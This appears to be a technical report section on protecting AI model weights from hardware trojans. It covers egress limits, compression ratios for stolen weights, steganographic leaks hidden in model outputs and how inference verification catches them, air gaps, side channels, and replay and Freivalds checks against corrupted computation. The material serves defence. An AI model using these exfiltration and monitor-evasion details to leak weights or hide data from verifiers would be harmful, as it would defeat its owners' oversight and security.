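Link encryption can't stop a leak that starts in an accelerator, because the accelerator holds the model in readable form. The owner of a cluster with suspect chips must assume that any of its thousands of accelerators may try to send the model out. A copy is useless to the attacker until it leaves the building. A cluster needs very few routes out, and buying from several vendors doesn't add any, although it does add chips that might leak.

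### The time to leak a model

An egress limit takes advantage of the sheer size of model weights. The time to leak a model is

T = W/(cB),

where W is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the attacker can compress them, and B is the outbound limit. The table applies this to a 2-terabyte (TB) model and a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) a second.

| What the attacker sends | Size | Time at 1 MB/s |
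|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed weights | 2 TB | 23 days |
| Weights at c = 16 | 125 GB | 1.4 days |
| Weights at c = 100 | 20 GB | 5.6 hours |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 32 millionths of a second |

Even at one bit per second, a trojan could leak the key in a little over four minutes, so an egress limit can protect weights but not keys.

The limit has to cover the whole cluster. If 100 servers each had a limit of 1 MB/s, each could send a different hundredth of the model, and together they could send all 2 TB in 5.6 hours, even without compression. Logs, remote maintenance and traffic from any other data center that holds a copy of the model also count towards B.

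T is the time the owner has to notice the theft and cut the connection. If nobody notices, a slow theft succeeds. To make the theft last a year at c = 100, the owner would have to set B to about 630 bytes a second, which is far too slow for a public AI service.

### Upload limits from proposal to practice

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued for limiting uploads in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He pointed out that a model may be larger than all the text it will ever produce. Suppose a future model takes up 100 TB and writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. If the text compresses to 0.1 bits per token, all the books together take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. The owner could then cap total uploads at a level high enough to serve every user but too low to let the weights out.

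The figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in a small experiment published with the proposal, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply force attackers to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defense.

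Public services now produce far more text relative to the size of their models. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. A reader's comment below the post puts both figures at 1–10 TB for a single data center. By either estimate, a busy service sends out as much data as its model contains in about a day. This rules out a lifetime cap on that service's output, though a cap on the rate can still delay exfiltration.

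The owner can lower B by keeping unnecessary data inside the cluster. Users already have their own prompts, so the cluster doesn't need to send them back. Most users also don't need the model's intermediate reasoning or rejected drafts.

Greenblatt also considered infected hardware. If an ordinary switch enforces the limit, a trojan in the switch could ignore it. The proposal therefore calls for upload cables that physically cannot carry data at high speeds, and for several separate monitors that each receive a copy of the outgoing light signal through an optical splitter. Some of the monitors would come from a different manufacturing process, in case the usual one had introduced a backdoor.

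In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its model weights. Its accompanying report lists them among measures against non-state attackers, who are weaker than a state that controls a foundry. Neither description suggests that Anthropic designed the controls to withstand trojans in the devices that enforce them.

### How far a thief can compress a model

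Companies usually compress a model by no more than a factor of four, because it still has to run quickly. A thief can compress it much further, because they can spend weeks repairing the damage after stealing it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a model can be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss.

The evidence for 16-fold compression is much better than for 100-fold. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then briefly retrained it on data equal to about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

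A model with 7 billion weights did worse, its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly 10-fold compression, but it had received only a twentieth as much repair training. The claim of 100-fold compression and beyond rests mainly on Llama 3 70B, whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits each. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the compressed model still worked. An owner should plan for c = 16 but treat c = 100 as possible, because larger models did seem easier to compress.

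Both ratios are relative to 16 bits per weight. If the 2 TB file already uses 8 bits per weight, the ratios are half as large and the leak takes twice as long.

This compression takes a lot of computation and memory, so a small hidden circuit could hardly do it alone. A trojan that gave the attacker control of a server could use the server's processors, but the extra work might be noticeable. The higher values of c therefore apply mostly to trojans that let an attacker run malicious software.

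The type of output a service sends its users can affect theft time even more than compression. Brown and colleagues modeled an attacker who steals a model with 1.8 trillion weights by hiding it in the answers to 200,000 fake accounts, using a tenth of the outgoing data. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft would take about 16 years under their assumptions, or about six months with 32-fold compression. Adding one image a day per account cuts these times to four months and under four days. The researchers suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and video, so that only text has to pass through the tightest bandwidth limit.

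They also studied three defenses that change the weights:

- Extra training made a model 3–10% harder to compress. Against c = 100, that would extend a 5.6-hour leak by about half an hour at most.
- Regularly transforming the weights, much as *Unextractable Protocol Models* does, gave uncertain protection. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo the transformation for a single layer at little cost, although relearning a whole model this way seemed much harder.
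- A watermark hidden in the weights recorded when and where each copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training.

The watermark is the most promising of the three, but it can only help identify a stolen copy that is later found. Brown and colleagues did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

### Text compression and tighter limits

A service that sends 1 TB of text a day needs about 11.6 MB/s on average, so it can't operate under the 1 MB/s limit unless it compresses its answers. One method places the same small language model, whose theft wouldn't matter, on both sides of the boundary. The small model predicts each word of the answer, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the predictions.

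*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* summarizes the results of *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) using the example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day. Without compression, the model could leak in one day. A general-purpose small model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, which would extend the leak to about 5 days. Versions trained for particular subjects compressed them to 9%, which would extend it to about 10 days. At 9%, the day's text is 90 GB, which is almost exactly what a 1 MB/s limit allows.

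Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible gave a further twofold gain on math and coding problems, extending the leak to about 20 days, but users would receive the shortened answers. In the most extreme method, the small model drafts an answer and asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits need to leave the protected side. The leak would take about 250 days if this method always worked. But it closed only 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones, so a service couldn't rely on it.

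These times assume steady traffic. A limit high enough for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity at night that an attacker can use. Egress limits also do little to protect small, valuable files. A company might run a public model with a private adapter, a set of added weights that can be as small as 100 MB. With an outbound limit of 1 GB a day, an adapter that size could leak in 2.4 hours.

### Re-running answers to find hidden messages

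A trojan could hide model weights in ordinary answers by influencing the choice between equally natural words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit this by checking whether the model would have chosen those words.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number then decides between them. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the choice is almost fixed. The method works as follows:

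1. A trusted system records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. It picks a random sample of answers that the inference server can't predict.
3. A separate verification server runs the same model on each prompt and answer, with the same seed, and calculates which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. It scores any difference by how likely it is to be an innocent rounding error.
5. Staff investigate servers or accounts with too many suspicious tokens.

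Checking is several times cheaper than writing, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

Some differences are innocent because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were uncertain for this reason. In a test of 1,000 responses from OpenAI's 4o-mini to the same prompt and seed, about 95% of the points in the text had only one continuation. On a Llama model the researchers ran themselves, the figure was 99.8%.

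A trojan can hide data without being detected only where more than one token is plausible. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, while wrongly flagging about 0.01% of legitimate tokens. At that rate, a 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the owner has to look for patterns over many answers. A small sample is enough to catch a careless attacker, because if 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

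The reported slowdown is at least 200-fold, so a 1 TB model that could leak in a day through 1 TB of text would take more than 200 days. This estimate assumes that the weights can't be compressed. With 16-fold compression (c = 16), the 200 days would fall to 12.5.

Text compression and verification work against different kinds of theft, so their benefits don't multiply. Compression lets the owner lower the cap, but it doesn't remove the attacker's choices between plausible tokens. For the 2 TB model and a service that writes 1 TB of text a day, the times are:

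| Theft | Attacker's rate | Uncompressed | c = 16 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with uncompressed text | 1 TB a day | 2 days | 3 hours | 29 minutes |
| Open, with compressed text and a 1 MB/s limit | 86 GB a day | 23 days | 1.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| Hidden from verification | 5 GB a day | 400 days | 25 days | 4 days |

In an open theft, the attacker replaces every answer with stolen data, and millions of users would notice within minutes. The owner could probably react in time to stop a theft that takes 1.4 days, but perhaps not one that takes 29 minutes. A hidden theft can continue unnoticed, so the owner needs the model to be out of date before the attacker has all of it, and neither 4 days nor 25 is long enough for that.

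### A verifier with the same trojan

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is honest. That assumption fails if the server uses the same infected accelerators as the service. Suppose the trojan changes certain tokens by a fixed rule that depends on the prompt, the seed and the weights. The verifier has the same inputs, so its trojan makes the same changes and the two results match. The trojans don't need to communicate or detect which chip is the verifier. A crude trojan might still cause a mismatch, because the verifier processes the whole answer at once while the inference server generates it one token at a time, but an owner shouldn't depend on that.

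The verifier therefore needs chips that don't share the trojan. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a GPU's protected mode or ordinary processors. The protected mode doesn't help against a foundry-level attacker, because a GPU with a trojan passes attestation. Ordinary processors help if they come from another foundry, like the Xeon 6, which Intel makes itself. They run large models slowly, but may be able to check a few hundred answers at a time. Older accelerators from another foundry could check more.

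Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the owner would have to measure the rate of innocent mismatches again. If that rate were higher, the owner would have to accept more false alarms or more room for hidden data.

Other parts of the system must also be free of the trojan. If a network card changes an answer after the system has recorded it, the verifier will check the original answer instead of the one the user received. The system should therefore record answers as close as possible to the point where they leave the cluster. An infected chip that can choose its own seeds could also hide data in that choice, and the resulting text would still pass verification.

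The weights could also leak through the verifier, but it only has to report whether an answer passed. If its connection carries one bit per second, a 2 TB model would take about 500,000 years to leak.

### Weight enclaves and air gaps

A cluster that doesn't serve the public can have much tighter limits. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives it two boundaries. The outer one is an air gap around the whole protected network. The inner one surrounds each "weight enclave," a group of computers within a single building that handle the weights and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers work outside the enclaves, and the less trusted experiments that AI systems write and run are also kept there.

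Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the protected network. A trojan that evades this limit still has to get its data across the air gap. The draft suggests reducing legitimate traffic with measures such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving programs that need a lot of data into the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the method only works if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They list the size of the limit as an open question. For a training run whose staff need little more than test scores and error messages, a limit of 1,000 bytes a second might be enough. A 2 TB model would then take 63 years to leave, or 4 years at c = 16 and about 230 days at c = 100.

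Serving a model to customers requires an external connection, so the full design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for internal research. According to the draft, AI developers will probably get a growing share of a model's value from such research.

With an air gap, B is zero for the network, but people and equipment still cross the boundary, and radio signals may too. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) studies how attackers can use embedded devices without a radio as radio receivers. A similar method could deliver a trigger to a trojan inside an isolated cluster, which is another reason to shield the building.

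### Keys and other small secrets

A stolen key is valuable when the attacker already has the data it unlocks. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a storage service. The backup may be terabytes, but only the key still has to cross the boundary. The same applies to encrypted drives shipped between sites and to encrypted traffic recorded from a fiber.

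No practical bandwidth limit can stop a trojan from leaking a key. To keep a 256-bit key inside for a year, the owner would have to hold every hidden channel below one bit in 34 hours. A trojan that can choose between two sending times every millisecond can leak 1,000 bits a second through timing alone, without adding a byte to the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

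A trojan can leak secrets through padding. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018) describes an encryption circuit that sends random padding when it has no data, so that an observer can't tell when it is busy. A trojan in the circuit encodes the secret key in that padding. According to the trojan's designers, statistical tests could not distinguish the result from real random data. Blocking triggers would not help, because the trojan is always on. An owner can avoid the problem by having a separate, trusted device generate the padding.

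Other trojans leak the key through the encrypted data itself. In *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (2020), the trojan interferes with one of the cipher's internal steps so that an attacker can work out the key from the output. The chip sends no extra data, so an egress limit doesn't stop the leak.

The owner's best protection is to make a single leaked key less useful. The owner can restrict access to backups, split each backup's key between chips from different foundries, as in Myst, and keep that key off the accelerators. Changing keys often protects future traffic, but it doesn't protect a backup encrypted under an old key if the attacker has already copied it.

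### Radio and power-line leaks

Every working chip gives off weak radio waves and draws slightly more or less power as it computes. A trojan can turn either into a signal that never passes through the network.

Published trojans of this kind mostly steal keys, as the four in the TalTech chip did. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) describes prototype chips whose cipher was designed to resist such measurements. At a particular clock frequency, the protection failed and the researchers recovered the key. The trojan generally doesn't add or remove any logic, so an inspector who counts circuits would find nothing.

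*AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (2026) cites several trojans that hide secrets in the transmissions of wireless chips, including one that researchers demonstrated in silicon. A cluster can avoid these trojans by containing no wireless chips, as the SL5 draft requires. Ordinary cables can also act as antennas. *ShieldBypass* (2026) cites work from 2025 on trojans that use the geometry of cables to amplify electromagnetic leaks.

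No published data rate appears to exist for a trojan that leaks data from an AI accelerator by emission, so the rates in this table are illustrative.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 100 MB adapter | 2 TB model at c = 100 | 2 TB model uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 4.3 minutes | 25 years | 5,100 years | 510,000 years |
| 1,000 bits/s | 0.3 seconds | 9 days | 5 years | 510 years |
| 1 million bits/s | Under a millisecond | 13 minutes | 1.9 days | 185 days |

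Emissions are therefore a serious threat to keys at almost any data rate, but they threaten weights only if the attacker can sustain a rate close to that of a network connection. Thousands of infected accelerators could each send a different part of the model, but the attacker's receiver would have to separate their signals from one another and from the noise of the whole cluster.

Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around the protected area and shielded racks for systems that process protected models. The racks must reduce signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, following a specification from the US National Security Agency. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so a signal that an attacker could otherwise read from 100 meters away would, in theory, be readable only within a millimeter of the rack.

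Racks need doors, power cables, cooling pipes and network connections, and each opening can weaken the shield. Fiber-optic cable helps because it doesn't conduct radio signals out of the rack. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels or a weaker specification would be enough.

The specification does not guarantee shielding outside its frequency range. *ShieldBypass* also cites DiskSpy, a 2025 attack that uses millimeter waves, well above 10 GHz, to read tiny vibrations of a hard drive from a distance. *ShieldBypass* itself studies leaks through a circuit's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, and finds that they can persist despite electromagnetic shielding.

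An attacker can also aim a radio signal at a computer. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) proposes doing this so that slow internal signals, which would hardly radiate by themselves, change the signal that comes back. A shield is especially useful here because the radio waves have to cross it twice, losing 200 decibels in total if each crossing removes 100.

Power cables have to pass through the shield. The TalTech chip's variations of a few microwatts would be a few billionths of what a large accelerator draws, so nobody is likely to detect them from outside the building. But a trojan could produce a much larger signal by briefly slowing the chip down. The SL5 draft requires dedicated power conditioning, which smooths the current so that someone measuring the supply line can't follow the activity inside. To hide the slowest signals, the owner would need enough stored energy, for instance in batteries,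 to even out changes lasting seconds or minutes.

### Discarded and returned hardware

A trojan can also store data in a component that someone later carries out of the cluster. Servers contain drives, and many circuit boards have small memory chips that keep their contents without power. A single discarded drive could hold the whole 2 TB model.

In a large fleet, even the small memory chips could be enough to leak the model. Suppose each accelerator board has 64 MB of permanent memory that the trojan can write to, and 2% of a fleet of 100,000 boards fail each month. If the owner returns all 2,000 failed boards to the vendor, the boards can carry a total of 128 GB, enough for the 2 TB model at c = 16. The trojan could also make a board fail once its memory was full. The attacker would still need access to the returned boards, perhaps through an accomplice at a repair center or by buying refurbished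 parts.

Redwood Research's proposal would prevent this by letting nothing leave the data center except staff, whom guards would search. Failed parts would stay inside until the owner destroyed them. The SL5 draft has no specific controls for disposing of equipment yet, but later versions are due to include existing government security standards.

Destroying failed boards is expensive because the owner usually forfeits warranty replacements and resale value. The owner could ask the vendor to repair boards on site, or to design them so that staff can remove every permanent memory chip before a return. Neither precaution covers memory hidden inside the accelerator. That memory would probably be too small to hold a useful part of the weights, but it could hold an encryption key, which needs only 32 bytes.

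## Result corruption: repeating and checking computations

A cluster that lets no secrets out can still train a damaged model or give its users wrong answers. A wrong result is usually the same size as a correct one and takes the same route, so monitoring traffic doesn't expose it. The owner has to check the computation itself, and how well a check works depends on how large and how frequent the errors are.

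### Random, broad and targeted errors

| Kind of corruption | During training | During inference |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Crashes, or sudden jumps in the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data) | Occasional nonsense |
| Broad degradation | A finished model that is somewhat worse at everything | Lower accuracy on all inputs |
| Targeted errors | A model that misbehaves only on inputs the attacker chose | Wrong answers only when a chosen input appears |

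Random errors mostly come from defective chips. An attacker gains more by degrading results broadly, which wastes a rival's training budget, or by causing targeted errors, which might make a coding model write insecure software for one customer.

An attacker can hide such errors by making them small or rare. Small errors can pass for rounding, even if every result contains one. Large errors are easy to recognize, but if only a few results contain them, the owner may never look at those results.

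Replacing the compromised chip ends corruption during inference, but corruption during training becomes part of the weights, which the owner then copies to every chip that runs the model. Recomputing an answer on a clean chip won't expose the problem, because both chips run the same damaged model. The owner therefore has to check training as it runs, or save enough data to check it later.

### Trojans in machine-learning accelerators

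A foundry usually makes an accelerator before the model it will run exists. Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a trojan that the attacker programs after the chip is in use. They put it into a commercial accelerator design, Xilinx's Vitis AI DPU, which ran a small traffic-sign recognition model. The trojan replaced 30 of the model's roughly 43,000 parameters as they entered the accelerator. The model then mistook stop signs for right-of-way signs, but only when a particular pattern covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

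*FINN-Tro* tested cruder effects on a PYNQ-Z1, a small board with a programmable chip. In its most damaging form, the trojan cut accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs. Both tests have ten categories, so the model did no better than guessing. The mildest form lowered accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points. The design software's own check missed the trojan because it runs a single input and then resets the circuit, and the trojan did not activate until the fifth input.

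A trojan that wears out the circuit can pass much longer tests. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* simulated four years of use for tampered multipliers made on a 22-nanometer process. The normal safety margin in their timing hid the wear at first. After four years, average accuracy losses were 51% for image-recognition networks, 26% for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for BERT, an early language model. An AI company might replace its accelerators before the worst damage appeared.

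These three experiments show that a small circuit can falsify results without slowing the chip. None of them used a data-center GPU or a modern large language model, so they don't show how easily an attacker could steer a much larger model.

### Memory bit flips as a stand-in for a trojan

Experiments with faulty memory give a better idea of how small changes affect large models. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so quickly that bits in neighboring rows flip. A trojan in an accelerator could change the same bits directly, with the same effect on the model.

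The Toronto result mentioned earlier, in which one bit flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, comes from *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). The model was ResNet50, which recognizes images, and four other image models did about as badly. The researchers found eight vulnerable bits in four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU.

The damaging bit flips hit the highest bit of a weight's exponent. Flipping that bit multiplies a 16-bit weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Flips in the low-order bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

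Language models are vulnerable to much subtler changes. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, flipped fewer than 50 bits in Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models to make them give false answers to chosen questions. In one example, the altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answered unrelated questions correctly. Guo and colleagues also cite experiments in which one bit flip crippled Qwen3-14B and fewer than 25 disabled language models' safety training. An ordinary accuracy test would probably catch the crippled model but not the one that gets the first president wrong.

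Error-correcting code (ECC) is the usual protection against flipped bits. On these GPUs, it repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two. *GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips on an A6000 with ECC turned off to gain read and write access to the GPU's memory. Later that year, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was not enough. It reported 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three across four workstation GPUs (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). ECC stops the GPU when it detects a double flip, but it can "correct" a triple flip to another wrong value without raising an alarm.

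Rowhammer itself may not threaten large clusters, because data-center accelerators generally use a different type of memory, called HBM. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA saw none on HBM2e cards under the newer attack. Even perfect ECC would not help against a trojan in the arithmetic circuits, because ECC protects numbers from changing in memory but cannot detect that the accelerator calculated them incorrectly.

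### How often chips fail by accident

Operators already deal with accelerators that return wrong results without an error signal, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) estimates that it affects about one device in a thousand. *LLM-PRISM* reports that silent data corruption caused six interruptions during the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The paper also cites Google's estimate of one silent data corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

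Those figures probably miss many cases. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dedicated detector at ByteDance found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training.

The ByteDance detector checks work that the cluster is already doing. It adds up the entries of some matrix products in two different ways and compares the totals. Training software also calculates some intermediate results twice to save memory, so the detector compares fingerprints of the two versions. If two totals differ suspiciously, it repeats part of the calculation and compares the results bit by bit. Much of the repeated work runs while a GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. Lei and colleagues kept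 the slowdown to 0.86% by checking only a sample of the matrix products.

Tests that take a GPU out of service do much worse. On eight machines with known faults, the vendor's diagnostic tests took hours and found two, while the ByteDance detector found all eight. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate ByteDance study, examined 23 defective GPUs and reports that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Some of the GPUs failed every time they repeated the work that had exposed their defects, but others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Many errors appeared only with certain operations or ranges of numbers.

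Age matters too. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it.

### Why these tests would miss a trojan

A defective chip doesn't wait for a trigger, so enough ordinary work will usually expose it. A trojan can stay dormant through every test.

Repeating work on the same chip may not help either. All the faults that Lei and colleagues observed were erratic, so two runs of the same calculation could differ. In one case, a small training job went wrong only once in 50 runs. But a trojan can make the same change every time, and then the fingerprints of the two runs match. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected intermittent faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that recomputing the latest training step limited the harm. An infected chip,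 however, might reproduce the corrupted step.

Comparing GPUs with each other works at ByteDance because most of the GPUs are healthy. When training behaves strangely, Zheng and colleagues' system divides the cluster into two groups, gives both the same data and looks for where their results diverge. If every GPU has the same trojan, the results may never diverge. A careful attacker would also avoid causing the strange behavior that starts the investigation.

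Training loss is a poor indicator of small errors. Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the tensor values in a training run by 1% and by 10%. The loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. More specialized detectors also miss many small faults. The one in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 78–86% of faults that altered 100,000 numbers at once, but only 41–43% of those that altered ten.

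### Duplicate runs and random replay

The most direct check is to run every calculation on two chips and compare the answers. This doubles the computing required, and a disagreement doesn't show which chip is wrong. With three chips, the owner can accept the majority answer, as SAFER PATH does, but this triples the computing required. Few owners could afford either for a large training run.

A cheaper option is to replay a random sample of the work on chips that don't share the trojan. If the owner replays each step with probability r, and the trojan corrupts k steps, the chance of replaying at least one corrupted step is

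1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 corrupted step | 100 corrupted steps | 300 corrupted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, an owner who replays a fraction r of steps has a 95% chance of catching a trojan by the time it has corrupted 3/r steps. Replay is therefore very effective against a trojan that degrades every step of a long training run, provided the errors are large enough to recognize. It is weak against a trojan that falsifies a single answer, which has a 90% chance of escaping even if the owner replays a tenth of all answers. If some answers are known to matter far more than others, the owner should check all of those and sample the rest.

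The infected chips must not be able to predict the sample, or the trojan could corrupt only results the owner won't check. The owner should choose the sample after the chips have finished the work, using random numbers from a source other than those chips. The chips doing the replay also need the exact inputs used in the original computation.

For training, those inputs include the weights at the start of the step. Saving them for every step would be impractical for a large model. The owner could instead replay everything since the last checkpoint, or check smaller units, such as one accelerator's work on one layer. With smaller units, r becomes the share of units replayed. If only one of a step's 1,000 units is wrong, replaying one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

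To replay 1% of the work of 100,000 accelerators, an owner would need about 1,000 clean accelerators of the same speed. With the much slower Samsung-made GPUs described earlier, the owner would need over 10,000 or would have to replay a smaller share.

Replay usually reveals an error after the cluster has used the result. In training, the owner can return to an earlier checkpoint, but first has to work out which checkpoints are clean, because the trojan may have corrupted steps before the one that exposed it. In inference, a user may already have acted on the answer. The owner could prevent this by withholding each answer until it passes the check, but would then have to check every answer.

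### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and checking a matrix product is much cheaper than calculating it. The standard method, which Freivalds published in 1977, works as follows:

1. The accelerator multiplies matrix A by matrix B and returns its answer, C.
2. A separate verifier stores C so that the accelerator can no longer change it.
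3. The verifier makes a random list of zeros and ones, v.
4. It multiplies B by v and then A by the result, which gives A(Bv). It also multiplies C by v.
5. If A(Bv) and Cv differ, C is wrong. If they match, the verifier can try again with a new v.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With v = (1, 1), the verifier finds that A(Bv) is (41, 93) while Cv is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With v = (1, 0), the verifier would miss the error because it would multiply the wrong entry by zero.

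*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why a wrong product passes one round at most half the time. If C is wrong, at least one entry of AB − C is not zero, and one position in v multiplies that entry. Once the verifier has chosen the rest of v, at most one of the two possible values for that position, zero or one, can make the errors in that row cancel. Ten independent rounds therefore miss a wrong product less than 0.1% of the time, and 20 rounds miss it at most about once in a million.

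The verifier can catch wrong products more often by drawing from more numbers than zero and one. *Maverick* (2026) gives the error bound for arithmetic in a finite field, such as whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near 2 billion, one round is enough for almost any purpose.

These bounds hold only if the accelerator can't obtain or predict v before it commits to an answer. In the example above, an accelerator that predicted v = (1, 1) could return (42, 51) as the second row. Both entries are wrong, but they add up to the correct 93. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the claimed product before drawing the secret random numbers.

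### What the check costs and where it fails

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while one round of the check takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, the matrix product takes a trillion multiplications and each round of the check takes about 300 million, so ten rounds add about 0.3% to the work.

Real chips don't easily achieve this. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured ten rounds of the check at 32-bit precision on three kinds of chip. Checking one vector at a time took 3–12% as long as the multiplication for matrices at least 16,384 wide, but several times as long for small ones. Processing all ten vectors together made the check six to seven times faster on NVIDIA's H100.

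For a verifier outside the accelerator, moving the data may be harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose the verifier already holds the weights, and the accelerator performs 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices then takes a millisecond. In that time, the verifier has to receive the other input matrix and the answer, which are 200 MB each at 2 bytes per number. That requires 400 gigabytes a second, four times what an 800-gigabit-per-second network link can carry. A verifier on the network could therefore check only a sample of products, and the replay formula would apply again.

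The saving also disappears when an accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when writing one user's answer a token at a time. *Maverick* notes that checking this product from scratch takes about as much work as calculating it. An owner can reduce the checking work by serving many users together, which turns their vectors into a matrix. Since the weights stay the same during inference, the verifier could also combine them with a secret random vector once and reuse the result for many answers.

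Freivalds' check must use the original matrices. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan swaps parameters before the multiplication, so an infected accelerator that checked its own work with the swapped parameters would find no error. A verifier with its own copy of the original parameters would detect the error. It would also have to check the steps between the matrix products, which Freivalds' method doesn't cover.

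The verifier can be much slower than the accelerator, so an owner could use host processors from another foundry or a small trusted chip.

### Which chips should do the second run

| Second run on | Accidental defect | Trojan in one accelerator design |
|---|---|---|
| The same chip | Reveals it, if the error doesn't repeat | Does nothing, if the trojan always makes the same change |
| Another chip of the same design | Reveals it | Does nothing, if both trojans make the same change |
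| Another vendor's chip from the same foundry | Reveals errors larger than normal rounding | Reveals the same errors, unless the attacker altered both designs to match |
| Another vendor's chip from another foundry | Reveals errors larger than normal rounding | Reveals the same errors, unless the attacker reached both foundries |

If two chips of different designs run the same computation and their results are compared, trojans in both would have to produce matching errors to escape detection. This is harder than making both chips fail, because the two designs divide up the work differently. An attacker with full access to a foundry that makes both chips might still manage it for a simple targeted error, such as replacing one answer with another.

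Some trojans would cause different errors even on identical chips. For example, a trojan that makes multipliers wear out early would probably cause failures at different times and on different inputs, because no two chips age in exactly the same way. Comparing results from ordinary GPUs might expose this trojan, although the owner could easily blame the errors on a bad batch of chips.

### Rounding differences and the errors they hide

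Chips from different vendors often give slightly different results even when none has a trojan, because the order of additions affects rounding. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers at a time, and the order and internal precision differ between chip designs.

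These differences accumulate over a training run, even on one vendor's chips. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the number of GPUs shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did. The owner would therefore learn very little from training a whole model twice on two vendors' chips and comparing the final weights. Comparing short pieces of work, with both chips given the same inputs each time, is better.

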